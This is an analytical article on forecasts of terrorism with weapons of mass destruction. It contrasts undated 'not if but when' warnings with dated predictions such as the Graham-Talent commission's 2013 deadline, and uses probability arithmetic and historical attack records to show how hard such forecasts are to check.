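# "Not if but when" and dated forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction

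## Background: the warnings and the attacks that happened

Since the 1990s, officials and experts, most of them American, have warned that terrorists will use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Some gave no date. On 2 April 1998, for example, the head of the US Army's Chemical and Biological Defence Command said that a chemical or biological attack was "no longer a question of 'if' but 'when'". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Stresses Threat of CBW Terrorism* (1998) quotes the remark to illustrate the US administration's view at the time that such an attack had become inevitable.

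Other warnings did give a date. *World at Risk* (2008), the best-known example, warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It was the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had created to carry on the work of the 9/11 Commission. The commission is usually called the Graham-Talent Commission, after the two former senators who led it, Bob Graham and Jim Talent.

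The 1998 remark gave no date for the attack, so no number of years without one can prove it wrong. The commission made a dated forecast, so anyone could check on 1 January 2014 whether the attack had happened. A date also matters to people who set budgets, since "when" could mean next month or next century.

### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

In everyday use, a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Ackerman and Pate use the term this way in *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*. So did Graham and Talent (2008), who listed all four types when they restated their forecast to the Senate on 11 December 2008 in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*. The definition doesn't depend on the number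 of victims, so a poisoned letter that hurts nobody is still a WMD attack.

American criminal law defines the term much more broadly. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), section 2332a of the federal criminal title, covers toxic chemicals, biological agents and toxins, devices that release dangerous radiation, and "any destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs and grenades. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and a threat, an attempt or a conspiracy is enough for the offence. From 1998 to 2004 the offence excluded chemical weapons such as nerve gas, which had a separate statute, but still included pipe bombs.

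Under this broad section of the criminal code, prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction, "namely, an improvised explosive device", at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013). The attack killed three people and injured more than 200, eight months before the Graham-Talent deadline. By the code's definition, it fulfilled the forecast, though the two chairmen plainly did not have such a bomb in mind when they gave the Senate their list of four types.

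Another federal definition, in the U.S. Code (*50 USC 2302*), is narrower. It covers weapons intended, or able, to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" with toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation, which excludes conventional explosives. The definition gives no figure for "significant". Because it is based on intention or capability, an attack that killed nobody would still qualify if the weapon could have killed hundreds.

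People who plan for disasters often have in mind only attacks that kill on a large scale. The commission leaned this way too. Its mandate covered all four types of weapon, but it decided early on to study only biological and nuclear ones because those could kill the most people. Its headline forecast still used the broad term.

An attack's death toll is only loosely connected to whether people call it WMD terrorism. Among the events that Ackerman and Pate discuss, nerve gas killed 12 people in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and a truck bomb killed 168 in Oklahoma City a month later. The attackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 with hijacked airliners. Only the Tokyo attack is WMD terrorism in the everyday sense.

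### The parts of a checkable forecast

In August 1961 John F. Wharton made a forecast that could be checked because it gave an event and a deadline. He wrote in the *Saturday Review* that, "barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States "not later than 1980". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009), a review essay by a long-standing critic of bioterrorism warnings, uses the line as its epigraph.

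Wharton forecast that a country would be devastated by a stated deadline, and he described this as almost certain. The forecast was easy to refute because nobody could have missed such an event, and if the deadline passed without it, he would be wrong. A forecast of "more likely than not" is harder to refute. Someone who gives an event a 55% chance expects it not to happen 45 times in 100, so one quiet period is only weak evidence against the forecast.

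Wharton's forecast carried the condition "barring a miracle", and the commission's carried "unless the world community acts". A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met, so checking it requires finding out both whether the event happened and whether the condition was met. If the forecaster never said what would count as a miracle or decisive action, the second check is impossible, and if the event doesn't occur, the forecaster can always say that the warning worked.

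Somebody also has to decide whether a forecast came true, preferably by rules fixed in advance, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Wharton could do without them, but a forecast of "a biological attack" needs them. They should specify whether a letter containing spores counts if nobody opens it, and whether the attacker must belong to a group or have a political motive. Even with clear rules, the answer may come late. The FBI did not name the man it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters until August 2008, so a forecast that depended on who sent them would have stayed open for seven years.

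Of the items on this list, "not if but when" includes an event, usually loosely defined, and a probability of 100%. It gives no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong.

### Why the warnings multiplied in the 1990s

Between 1995 and 2001, the most common way of presenting bioterrorism was "not a matter of whether; just when," according to Leitenberg's monograph for the US Army War College, *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). In the foreword, Douglas Lovelace, who directed the institute that published the monograph, traced the new concern to a few developments that came close together.

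Around 1990 the US government began to suggest that more and more states, and even terrorist groups, were seeking biological weapons. Between 1989 and 1992 Western governments learned that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons programme in history and had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, since ratifying it in 1975. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had run a secret programme since 1974 and had stockpiled agents and delivery systems before the 1991 Gulf War.

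The discussion moved from states to terrorists after members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains in March 1995. Investigators then discovered that the cult had also tried for years, without success, to make biological weapons. The Oklahoma City bombing followed within weeks. According to Ackerman and Pate, some analysts concluded that religion was replacing politics as the main motive of terrorism, and that religious groups would feel fewer constraints on killing large numbers of people. Poorly guarded weapons materials in the former Soviet Union added to the concern.

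These discoveries were real and gave grounds for alarm, but it is less clear how much they implied about terrorists. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes had state budgets, institutes and trained staff. Leitenberg argued in 2005 that the word "bioterrorism" obscured this difference because it let people credit small groups with what only governments had managed.

Even the spread of offensive biological programmes among states looks doubtful in hindsight. US officials put the number of states with such programmes at four in 1972, ten by 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001. Their figure then fell to about six by 2008, as they took countries off the list and hedged their claims about those that remained. In his 2009 essay, Leitenberg suggested that the true figure for the 1970s and 1980s may have been four or five, and that the trend may have been more or less flat.

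The domestic figures also seemed to show a growing danger. The FBI opened 37 cases involving weapons of mass destruction in 1996, 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and 112 of the 1998 cases were biological. But its caseload included threats, and Leitenberg complained that statistics from these years counted hoaxes as biological events, so such figures reflect public fascination with anthrax at least as much as danger.

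According to Lovelace, Congress appropriated nearly $30 billion within four years of the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, with almost no analysis of the threat to support the spending.

### The attacks that took place

The list below covers the best-known attacks since 1984. It would be far longer if it included hoaxes, foiled plots, minor poisonings and failed programmes, such as the biological weapons work of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Use by states is listed separately at the bottom because the warnings were about terrorists.

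| Date and place | Agent | Perpetrator | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, The Dalles, Oregon | Salmonella | Rajneeshee cult | 0 | 751 |
| March 1995, Tokyo | Sarin | Aum Shinrikyo | 12 at first count; 13 or 14 in later ones | From over 1,000 to 5,500, depending on the count |
| Autumn 2001, US mail | Anthrax | Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | 22, including the dead |
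| October 2006 to mid-2007, Iraq | Chlorine, with explosives | Al-Qaeda in Iraq and its allies | Dozens, mostly from the blasts | Hundreds |
| April and May 2013, US mail | Ricin | James Everett Dutschke and Shannon Richardson, in separate cases | 0 | None seriously |
| 2014 to 2017, Iraq and Syria | Chlorine and sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Few confirmed; no agreed total | Hundreds |
| September 2020, US mail | Ricin | Pascale Ferrier | 0 | 0 |
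| **State use:** August 2013, Ghouta, Syria | Sarin | Syrian government, according to the US and its allies | Estimates from several hundred to over 1,400 | Thousands |
| **State use:** April 2017, Khan Shaykhun, Syria | Sarin | Syrian government, according to international investigators | Roughly 80 to 100 | Hundreds |
| **State use:** 2018, Salisbury and Amesbury, England | Novichok nerve agent | Russian military intelligence, according to the British government | 1 | 4 seriously |

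The Oregon figure comes from *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Zilinskas 1999), which took it from a 1997 epidemiological study by Török and colleagues. The cult contaminated ten salad bars, hoping to sway a local election. Nobody died, and Leitenberg wrote in 2009 that bioterrorism had killed no US citizens in the twentieth century.

The sources agree on the initial death toll in Tokyo but disagree widely about the number of injured. Ackerman and Pate give over 1,000, and the Potomac Institute gives 5,500. The gap probably depends on who is counted, since thousands of people went to hospital that day, many with slight symptoms or none. Tokyo was the cult's second lethal sarin attack. The first was the year before in the city of Matsumoto, where seven people died at the time.

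The anthrax letters are the only biological attack listed that killed anyone, and they fit badly with the warnings of the 1990s, which mostly described international terrorist groups. Ivins had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for 27 years, 20 of them with anthrax. He died before going to trial, so no court has tested the FBI's conclusion that he sent the letters. Leitenberg argued that if the FBI is right, the case shows what a trained insider with a government laboratory can do, but shows very little about what al-Qaeda could have done. He treated the letters as an outlier and stated that no terrorist group had ever carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. The letters could fairly count as a success for a forecast of "bioterrorism" made in 2000, but not for a forecast of an attack by a foreign terrorist organisation.

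In Iraq, attackers added chlorine to vehicle bombs. The explosions caused most of the deaths, and the gas sickened people nearby. Under the everyday definition, these were chemical attacks by terrorists. If the commission's forecast is read broadly, the type of event it predicted had already happened several times in the two years before the commission began writing. Islamic State's attacks are better documented in one respect, because joint investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, formally held the group responsible for using sulfur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Islamic State also governed territory at the time, which puts it somewhere between a terrorist group and a state.

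How many of these attacks count as WMD attacks depends on the definition. If any use of a chemical or biological agent by a non-state attacker counts, there have been many, including the ricin letters of spring 2013. If the agent itself must kill a hundred people in one attack, none of the terrorist attacks qualifies. Ghouta clearly meets that threshold and falls within the commission's five years, but the accused there is a government fighting a civil war.

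## "Not if but when": claims without a date

The phrase was already common when the Army commander said in April 1998 that an attack was no longer a question of "if". Leitenberg found that it was the usual way of presenting bioterrorism from 1995 to 2001, and compared its success to that of an old soap-powder slogan, "Duz Does Everything". He named D. A. Henderson and Michael Osterholm as its main popularisers and wrote that they had used it in innumerable press, radio and television interviews, though he cited no specific interview.

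Both were epidemiologists. Henderson had directed the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox and then founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University. Osterholm was Minnesota's state epidemiologist until 1999. In *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, Henderson (1998) made a more careful claim than the slogan, writing that biological terrorism was "more likely than ever before". That claim is about a trend, and it would be true if the annual probability had doubled from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. He went further in March 1999. According to McManus, in *'Concerns Are Very Real'*, he told an audience at the National Institutes of Health that the consensus was that "a bioterrorist event is likely in the next decade", and that it could be catastrophic. This forecast had a rough deadline, and the anthrax letters arrived two and a half years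 later.

Osterholm came closer to the catchphrase. In 1998 an interviewer for Frontline's *Michael Osterholm* asked him how much Americans should fear that terrorists would eventually use biological weapons. He replied that no other public health problem would cause panic and death as bioterrorism will, "and that's a given". His reasons were that several kinds of terrorist group wanted to do it, that the infectious agents were easier to obtain, and that anyone could now build a device for spreading them from parts sold in electronics shops. He gave no date for an attack, but he said that some cults expecting civilisation to end in 2000 were seeking biological weapons. The year 2000 passed without such an attack, which removed one of his reasons for worry but did not disprove his claim.

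Cataloguers at the US Justice Department's library wrote in their summary of *Living Terrors* (Osterholm and Schwartz, 2000) that the question of "if" had given way to "when". Osterholm certainly used the phrase "not if but when" himself a few years later, but about pandemic influenza. Such warnings about terrorism usually had no date, though President Clinton in 1999 and Senator Bill Frist in 2005 attached rough dates to theirs.

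### The warnings of May 2002

Over three days in May 2002, senior members of the Bush administration made a series of predictions that sounded alike but concerned different events.

On Sunday 19 May, Vice President Dick Cheney said another terrorist attack on the United States was "not a matter of if, but when" (Guggenheim, *Cheney: Terror attack all but certain*, Associated Press). He called an attack almost a certainty and said it could happen the next day, the next week or the next year. He was talking about terrorist attacks with any weapon.

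The next day the director of the FBI, Robert Mueller, told a meeting of district attorneys that there would be another terrorist attack and that "we will not be able to stop it". When asked about individual suicide bombers like those in Israel, he expected to see them in America too and said of them, "I think it's inevitable", according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Warns Future Terrorist Attacks "Inevitable"* (2002).

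Only Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was talking about weapons of mass destruction. On Tuesday he told a Senate subcommittee that terrorists would "inevitably" obtain such weapons and would use them without hesitation. He said that Iraq, Iran, Syria, Libya and North Korea were developing them and would supply them to terrorists with whom they already had links. Lumpkin (2002), also writing for the Associated Press, presented this as the latest in a series of official statements that another attack was inevitable. It was, but the presentation obscured the fact that the other statements were not about weapons of mass destruction.

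Two days later Rumsfeld restated the claim on CNN's *Wolf Blitzer Reports* (2002). He said that because hostile states had these weapons and dealt with terrorists, one had to expect that terrorist networks would get them "at some point in the future". "That's all I said," he added. But his claim to the senators had been somewhat stronger, because it also included terrorists using the weapons.

The two predictions are about different things, which affects how they are scored. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 made Cheney's statement true, but it is relevant to Rumsfeld's only under the criminal code's very broad definition of a weapon of mass destruction. Rumsfeld's statement was in one sense already true when he made it, because Aum Shinrikyo had obtained and used sarin seven years earlier. Islamic State's later chlorine and mustard attacks also fulfilled it for chemical weapons. No terrorist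 has used a nuclear weapon, but Rumsfeld set no deadline for that.

The warnings came just after the public learned that President Bush had been told in an intelligence briefing in August 2001 that al-Qaeda might try to hijack aircraft. Democrats wanted an independent inquiry. An unnamed senior official told Lumpkin that the blunt new language would give Americans better notice and also protect Bush from second-guessing if there was another attack. The White House press secretary denied any organised campaign, and Rumsfeld told CNN that he had been saying the same thing for up to a year. Both accounts could be right, since a politician can sincerely expect an attack and also see the advantage of having predicted it.

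The people who had to act on the warnings found little in them to use. Tom Ridge, who ran the White House office of domestic security, left the national alert level at yellow, the third-highest of five, because the underlying intelligence "wasn't actionable". Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and later led the commission that forecast an attack by 2013, said the latest intelligence was "nonspecific" and pointed to no particular course of action beyond being generally more vigilant.

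### Why quiet years can't refute the claim

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper discussed statements with this logical form, which he called strictly existential. They claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when, such as "there are white ravens". One white raven is enough to prove the claim, but finding only black ones doesn't refute it, because a white one may be somewhere else and nobody can search the whole of space and time. Popper concluded that observation can't refute such claims, not that they are false or meaningless.

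The claim "Terrorists will use a biological weapon" has no deadline. A single attack would confirm it, but no number of years without one counts against it, because an attack could still come later. Only a deadline, such as the one the Graham-Talent commission set, provides a date on which to check the claim.

This lopsidedness affected how people judged the warnings in 2001. Drexler (2002), in *Bioterror*, described the earlier warnings as a chorus of "It's not if... but when" and wrote that they had come true sooner than most people expected. At a panel discussion covered in Minnesota Daily's *Panel discusses state bioterrorism readiness bill*, Osterholm said that there had been "so much telling us that this would happen". If nobody had sent the anthrax letters, the lack of an attack that autumn would not have counted against the warnings, because they gave no date.

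The letters also confirmed rather little. The phrase doesn't specify who will attack, with what, or how many people will die, so a scientist at an Army laboratory who killed five people satisfied it as well as a foreign group that killed fifty thousand would have. The warnings accompanying the phrase were much more specific. In his Frontline interview, Osterholm described a scenario in which a box the size of a thermostat, attached to an airport wall with Velcro, infected thousands of people with smallpox.

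### What "when" leaves open

The phrase can be true and still be nearly useless for planning. To see why, suppose that the annual probability of an attack is the same every year; call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − *p*. If one year's luck has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one attack in *n* years is whatever remains:

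1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is above zero, then (1 − *p*) is below one, and multiplying it by itself repeatedly brings the product arbitrarily close to zero. The chance of an attack therefore approaches 100% however small *p* is, but the speed varies greatly with *p*. A convenient measure of that speed is the median wait, the time by which the chance of an attack reaches one half. It equals log 0.5 divided by log (1 − *p*).

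| Annual probability | Chance within a four-year presidential term | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 99.5% | 7 years |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 39.5% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 693 years |

"Not if but when" is true in every row. Someone who believes the top row should expect an attack before today's schoolchildren grow up. In the bottom row, the chance of an attack reaches 50% only after about as many years as have passed since the Black Death.

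Showing that *p* is above zero takes very little evidence. In *'It can't happen here': You better think again* (2000), Michael Bell of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had led the writing of a guidance paper on bioterrorism, warned hospitals outside the big cities against complacency. He said it was impossible to call any particular site "absolutely safe". Nobody could disagree, and if the annual probability *p* is constant, any value above zero implies an eventual attack.

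In 2002, the US government was considering whether to vaccinate the public against smallpox before any attack, a decision that depended heavily on which row of the table was right. On NBC News' *Meet the Press* (2002), the host, Tim Russert, told Cheney that vaccinating 300 million Americans would kill about a thousand of them through side effects. Cheney didn't remember the exact numbers but agreed that some people would be harmed and that one had to weigh this against the protection. According to Drexler, immunity starts to wane about ten years after vaccination, so the third column of the table gives roughly the chance that the protection would be needed in time. If the annual probability of a smallpox attack is 10%, vaccinating everyone in advance saves lives on balance if it would prevent more than about 1,500 deaths in the attack. At 1% the figure rises to about 10,500, and at 0.1%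 to about 100,000. This crude calculation ignores the option of vaccinating people after the first cases appear, but even a refined one would need a probability, which "not if but when" doesn't provide.

Years without an attack can also be evidence against a forecast that gives an annual probability, but not against "not if but when". If the annual probability were 10%, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be only 12%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. Twenty such years are therefore good evidence against the top row of the table but not against the bottom one, and someone who believes the annual risk is high should lower their estimate. Because "not if but when" remains true either way, someone can use it with the urgency of the top row and, as the years go by, retreat to the bottom one without having to revise the claim.

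### Buffett's two charts

Warren Buffett, who built the insurance and investment company Berkshire Hathaway, applied the same arithmetic to nuclear terrorism. Hogg (2016), in *Berkshire AGM transcribed*, summarised his view of a terrorist nuclear explosion as "not a matter of if, but when". Carrier Management (2022) reported that Buffett told shareholders in 2022 that the world was "flipping a coin every day" on nuclear destruction. A coin flipped every day eventually lands on the bad side, though a heavily weighted coin will probably take longer to do so.

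Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, credits Buffett with rebutting, in two charts, critics' objection that an attack could not be both "inevitable" and "preventable". If the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack stays at 10% a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one attack is 99.5%. If governments cut the annual chance to 1%, the chance of no attack in those 50 years is 60.5%.

The sums are correct, and over 50 years they answer the critics, because an attack can be "inevitable" if nobody acts and still be "preventable". But the 10% annual probability is an assumption, introduced with an "if", and so is the 1%. The charts show what follows from an annual probability but don't help estimate it. They also stop at 50 years, which favors the argument. If the lower risk continued, the chance of avoiding an attack would fall to 37% after 100 years and 13% after 200. Strictly speaking,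 a permanent cut from 10% to 1% postpones an attack rather than preventing it, though it moves the median wait from 7 years to 69, an enormous gain for everyone now alive.

Buffett didn't need a date to prohibit his companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism. He had concluded that an attack was virtually inevitable and would be devastating. An insurer that can't survive or can't price a certain kind of loss may sensibly refuse to cover it, whether the annual risk is 10% or 1%. Governments usually can't decline the risk, and they have to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on it this year.

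### When "when" becomes "never"

All of this rests on a constant *p*, or at least one that never sinks too low. Suppose instead that the annual probability starts at 10% and falls by a fifth every year, because guards, inspectors and police get steadily better at their work. It is 10% in the first year, 8% in the second, 6.4% in the third and about 1.3% in the tenth. The chance that the attack never comes is the product of all the yearly chances of escape:

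0.9 × 0.92 × 0.936 × 0.949 × …

The product levels off at about 0.60 instead of shrinking to zero, so there is a 60% chance that the event never happens. Someone who said "not if but when" at the start would probably have been wrong, even though the risk in the first year was as high as in Buffett's more alarming chart. Nobody could ever prove the claim wrong, because there would still be a small chance of an attack in every later year.

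Whether the attack is certain to happen eventually depends on how fast the risk falls. If the annual probabilities add up to a finite total, as they do here (10% + 8% + 6.4% and so on comes to 50%), there is a real chance that it never happens. If the annual probability fell more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the total would grow without limit, which makes the attack certain eventually, though the median wait would exceed 500 years.

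The claim can also fail because the attack may be impossible for the people in question. If there is a 20% chance that no terrorist group will ever master the production and spreading of a contagious agent, the probability of such an attack cannot exceed 80%, whatever the formula gives for the remaining cases. Leitenberg thought the warnings of the 1990s left out this possibility. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried, and in his judgement neither had got past the early steps of obtaining a virulent strain and learning to work with it.

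Anyone who says "not if but when" assumes that the attack is feasible and implicitly predicts that nobody will ever reduce the risk fast enough and keep it down. That prediction may be right, but it needs its own argument, which people who used the phrase seldom gave.

### Earthquakes and pandemics

The phrase has respectable uses. In about 2006, for example, Osterholm told Minnesota Monthly that an influenza pandemic was "not a matter of if but when". The magazine's article, *The Pandemic Prophecy*, compared pandemics with earthquakes, hurricanes and tsunamis, and supported this with a record of ten influenza pandemics in 300 years, including three in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

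A record of ten events in 300 years supplies the missing number, a rate of about 3.3% a year. That means a 29% chance in any decade and a median wait of about 20 years. Leitenberg objected to "not if but when" as a claim about bioterrorism, but he accepted a similar interval for influenza, a pandemic every 20 to 30 years. A hospital manager can use such an interval to plan. She knows that a pandemic is likely during her career but unlikely in the coming winter, and she can choose between a stockpile that lasts five years and one that lasts twenty.

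The next influenza pandemic came in 2009, about three years after the interview. It was far milder than the repeat of 1918 that Osterholm feared and came from a different strain from the bird flu he was watching. Michael Leavitt, a former US health secretary, used the same words about pandemics in CIDRAP News' *Osterholm plays detective, general in 'Deadliest Enemy' book*, an article on Osterholm's 2017 book, and Covid-19 followed within three years. So even in its best case, the phrase is a good guide to whether something will happen but says little about how bad it will be. The three pandemics of the twentieth century each killed between about a million and perhaps a hundred million people.

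Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction has no comparable record. The attacks since 1984 are few and so different from one another that any rate depends on which ones are counted. No biological attack in that period killed a hundred people, but that can only set an upper limit on the risk. If the annual probability were 6%, fifty years without such an attack would occur less than one time in twenty, so a run of that length is evidence against a probability much higher than 6%. It isn't enough to distinguish with any confidence between 1%, 0.1% and zero, and the table above shows how different the policy implications of those probabilities would be.

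In his 1998 article, Henderson listed four common excuses for ignoring the danger of biological weapons and rejected them all. One was that the weapons had been used too rarely for anyone to expect their use. Iraq had filled bombs and rockets with anthrax, and Aum Shinrikyo had acquired anthrax cultures and drone aircraft fitted with spray tanks. A Russian laboratory that held smallpox was half empty, and scientists had left it for unknown destinations. Henderson was right that a short record can't rule out a new danger, particularly when people's abilities are changing. An argument from motives and abilities is a legitimate substitute for a record, but it doesn't produce a rate, and the comparison with earthquakes needs a rate to be useful.

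Henderson had a better argument for preparing that didn't depend on the date. McManus reported that he told the 1999 meeting stronger public health services would be worthwhile "even if no incidents of bioterrorism occur", because they would also catch new infectious diseases and food poisoning. National Guard units trained to respond to an attack would be useful only if one came, while epidemiologists and hospital staff would be at work every day. For such measures, "not if but when" does little harm, because the spending would be sensible at almost any probability of attack. The argument is much weaker for a smallpox vaccine, which does nothing against influenza and harms some of the people who receive it.

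### Leitenberg's reply

Leitenberg objected that bioterrorism had always been a matter of both "whether" and "when", and that both depended on policy. He pointed out that those who called for preparation already believed that action could limit the consequences of an attack, and he saw no reason to treat its occurrence and timing as fixed. He granted that an attack at some time over the coming decades was perhaps "a given", but added that a great deal could intervene before then.

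Terrorism differs most from earthquakes in that terrorists might respond to public warnings. Leitenberg thought that warnings could make an attack more likely because they aroused interest in biological weapons "in the wrong audiences". Anyone who publicly says that an attack is certain, cheap and easy is advising potential attackers as well as hospitals.

Henderson had also worried about this, and wrote in 1998 that he had hesitated to publicise the subject in case it tempted someone to experiment. Events of the previous 12 to 18 months had then convinced him that "likely perpetrators already envisage every possible scenario". Al-Qaeda apparently had not, because Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a memo of April 1999 that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies kept saying how simply they could be made. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal*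 later recovered the memo from an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul. One memo doesn't show how much the publicity mattered, and al-Qaeda's programme failed. But the memo is evidence against the view that talking about the danger could do no harm because terrorists had already thought of everything.

If Leitenberg is right, the annual probability depends partly on what governments do and say, and a warning can raise or lower it. That makes an undated warning even harder to assess, because years without an attack may mean that the danger was always small or that the warning prompted measures that reduced it.

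### Cheney's answer to Russert

On 8 September 2002, three days before the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Russert reminded Cheney on Meet the Press of his remark that another attack was "not a matter of if, but when". He asked whether Cheney was surprised that terrorists had not struck again in the past year. Russert said the remark was about eight months old, but Cheney had made it in May, less than four months earlier.

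"I can't say that I'm surprised," Cheney replied. He said that long periods had often passed between major attacks, and listed the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, the attack on the warship *Cole* in 2000, and September 2001. He said the government had also improved its defences, arrested many members of al-Qaeda and driven the organisation out of its bases in Afghanistan. He did not know whether the group had planned another major attack in the meantime, but he thought it probably had and that "we probably deterred some attacks". He added that the problem was obviously not solved.

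The point about gaps is sound. Four major attacks in eight and a half years is roughly one every two years, so a year without one is not surprising. Cheney had a short list of past attacks to count for terrorism in general, but that kind of evidence was missing for weapons of mass destruction. The point about deterrence may also be sound, but Cheney offered it as a suspicion and named no attack that the government had stopped.

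Together, the two explanations could account for a gap of any length, since a short gap would be normal and a long one would show that the defences were working. To learn something from the absence of an attack, Russert would have needed to know how long a gap would count against Cheney's view of the danger. Instead, he asked whether intelligence agencies were picking up more chatter from al-Qaeda as the anniversary approached.

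## Loose dates, loose words and disputed events

Readers of a dated forecast know when to check it, but they may not know what to look for. John Wharton's forecast was easy to check. On 19 August 1961, six days after East Germany began to close off West Berlin, he published a prediction that war would devastate the United States by the end of 1980. The country was intact on New Year's Day 1981, so he was wrong. Some later warnings about terrorism also had dates but were much harder to score.

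### Clinton's "next few years"

On 21 January 1999 two *New York Times* reporters asked President Bill Clinton how worried Americans should be about terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. According to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he replied that in the very near term they "probably shouldn't be too worried". He then asked whether it was nearly certain that some group, "probably a terrorist group", would one day attempt "either the use or the threat of a chemical or biological operation". He answered that this was "highly likely to happen sometime in the next few years".

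"A few years" might mean three or five, so a critic and a defender could disagree about when to check. The event in Clinton's forecast is defined even more loosely, because a threat is enough to fulfill it. He mentioned that California had had more than a dozen false alarms over anthrax in the previous month. If a hoax counts as a threat, what he forecast was already happening there.

| What counts | What happened | Result |
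|---|---|---|
| A threat or an attack, by anyone | Anthrax hoaxes, already frequent | True, but trivially |
| An attack by anyone | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | True within three years |
| An attack by a group in the United States | No known case | False |
| An attack by a group anywhere | Chlorine bombs in Iraq from October 2006, the best-known case | Nearly eight years, too late for "a few" |

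The second row is probably closest to what he meant. He spent much of the interview on vaccine stockpiles, a crop duster spraying a crowd in Washington, and terrorists who might hire a scientist to alter anthrax, so he had real attacks in mind. On that reading he deserves some credit, since bioterrorism had not killed any Americans in the twentieth century.

But Clinton said "some group", and the FBI concluded that a single Army scientist had sent the letters. In the autumn of 2001 an escaped prisoner, Clayton Waagner, posted hundreds of hoax letters containing harmless powder to abortion clinics in the name of the Army of God, an extreme anti-abortion movement. It is also unclear from Clinton's wording whether this would count as a threat by a group or by one man using a group's name.

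Some of the press reported a firmer forecast than Clinton had made. Democracy Now!'s *Clinton's Anti-Terrorism Proposal*, broadcast four days after the interview, reported a warning that terrorists were highly likely to mount a biological, chemical or computer attack on the mainland United States. This version left out mere threats and added computer attacks. It also specified a location, which was a fair inference because Clinton had just been talking about American cities. The reported forecast is easier to score, and it failed for chemical and biological weapons, but it would be unfair to hold Clinton to a forecast he never made.

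Clinton's own forecast became looser over the year. On 22 December the television interviewer Charlie Rose asked him whether he expected a terrorist attack in the United States in the next 10 or 20 years, and mentioned germ warfare. Clinton answered that it was "highly likely that someone will try", according to The White House's *Interview of the President by Charlie Rose of 60 Minutes II* (1999), and went straight on to the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City. Eleven months earlier he had spoken of a group, but "someone" could be a lone scientist or almost any would-be bomber. An unsuccessful attempt would clearly fulfil the new forecast, and it was no longer obvious that the weapon had to be chemical or biological.

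In January Clinton also told the reporters that he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say 20 years later, "Clinton was a kook; nothing happened." He added that this would be true "in no small measure because of the efforts we've made". That is a reasonable defence of spending money on vaccines, since a precaution can be worth paying for even if the danger never arrives. But it also makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. An attack would have shown that he was right to warn, and he had already explained the absence of one by crediting his own policy.

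### Frist's inevitable attack

Senator Bill Frist, a surgeon who led the Republicans in the Senate, gave a clearer deadline. In January 2005 he called biological weapons the greatest existential threat in the world and, as Leitenberg quotes him, predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within the next ten years. Frist had co-written the legislation that began the large increase in American biodefence spending.

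His claim combines the certainty of "not if but when" with a date, which makes it unusually easy to refute. Ten years without an attack would disprove a forecast that one was inevitable in that time, but not a forecast that one was likely.

A reader in January 2015 first had to decide whether the decade had been quiet. The ricin letters of spring 2013 might count as bioterrorism, because American law lists toxins alongside biological agents. Leitenberg would probably have disagreed, because he describes extracting ricin from castor beans as a chemical process that doesn't involve growing organisms. A few poisoned letters are also surely not what a politician means by an existential threat.

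The attack Frist described did not come, so the reader should have concluded that he was wrong to call it inevitable within ten years. How far the reader should also have lowered their estimate of the danger depends on what they believed before. Suppose that in 2005 one person put the chance of a serious attack at 99% over the decade, and another put it at 1% a year. The first person gave a decade without such an attack a chance of 1%, and the second gave it about 90%. The quiet decade was therefore about 90 times more probable under the second person's estimate than under the first's. This likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 is strong evidence for the second estimate over the first.

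The same quiet decade, however, is only weak evidence for an annual probability of 1% over one of 5%. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90% at 1% a year and 60% at 5%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1. In 2015 a reader could dismiss Frist's claim and still reasonably worry about an annual risk of a few per cent.

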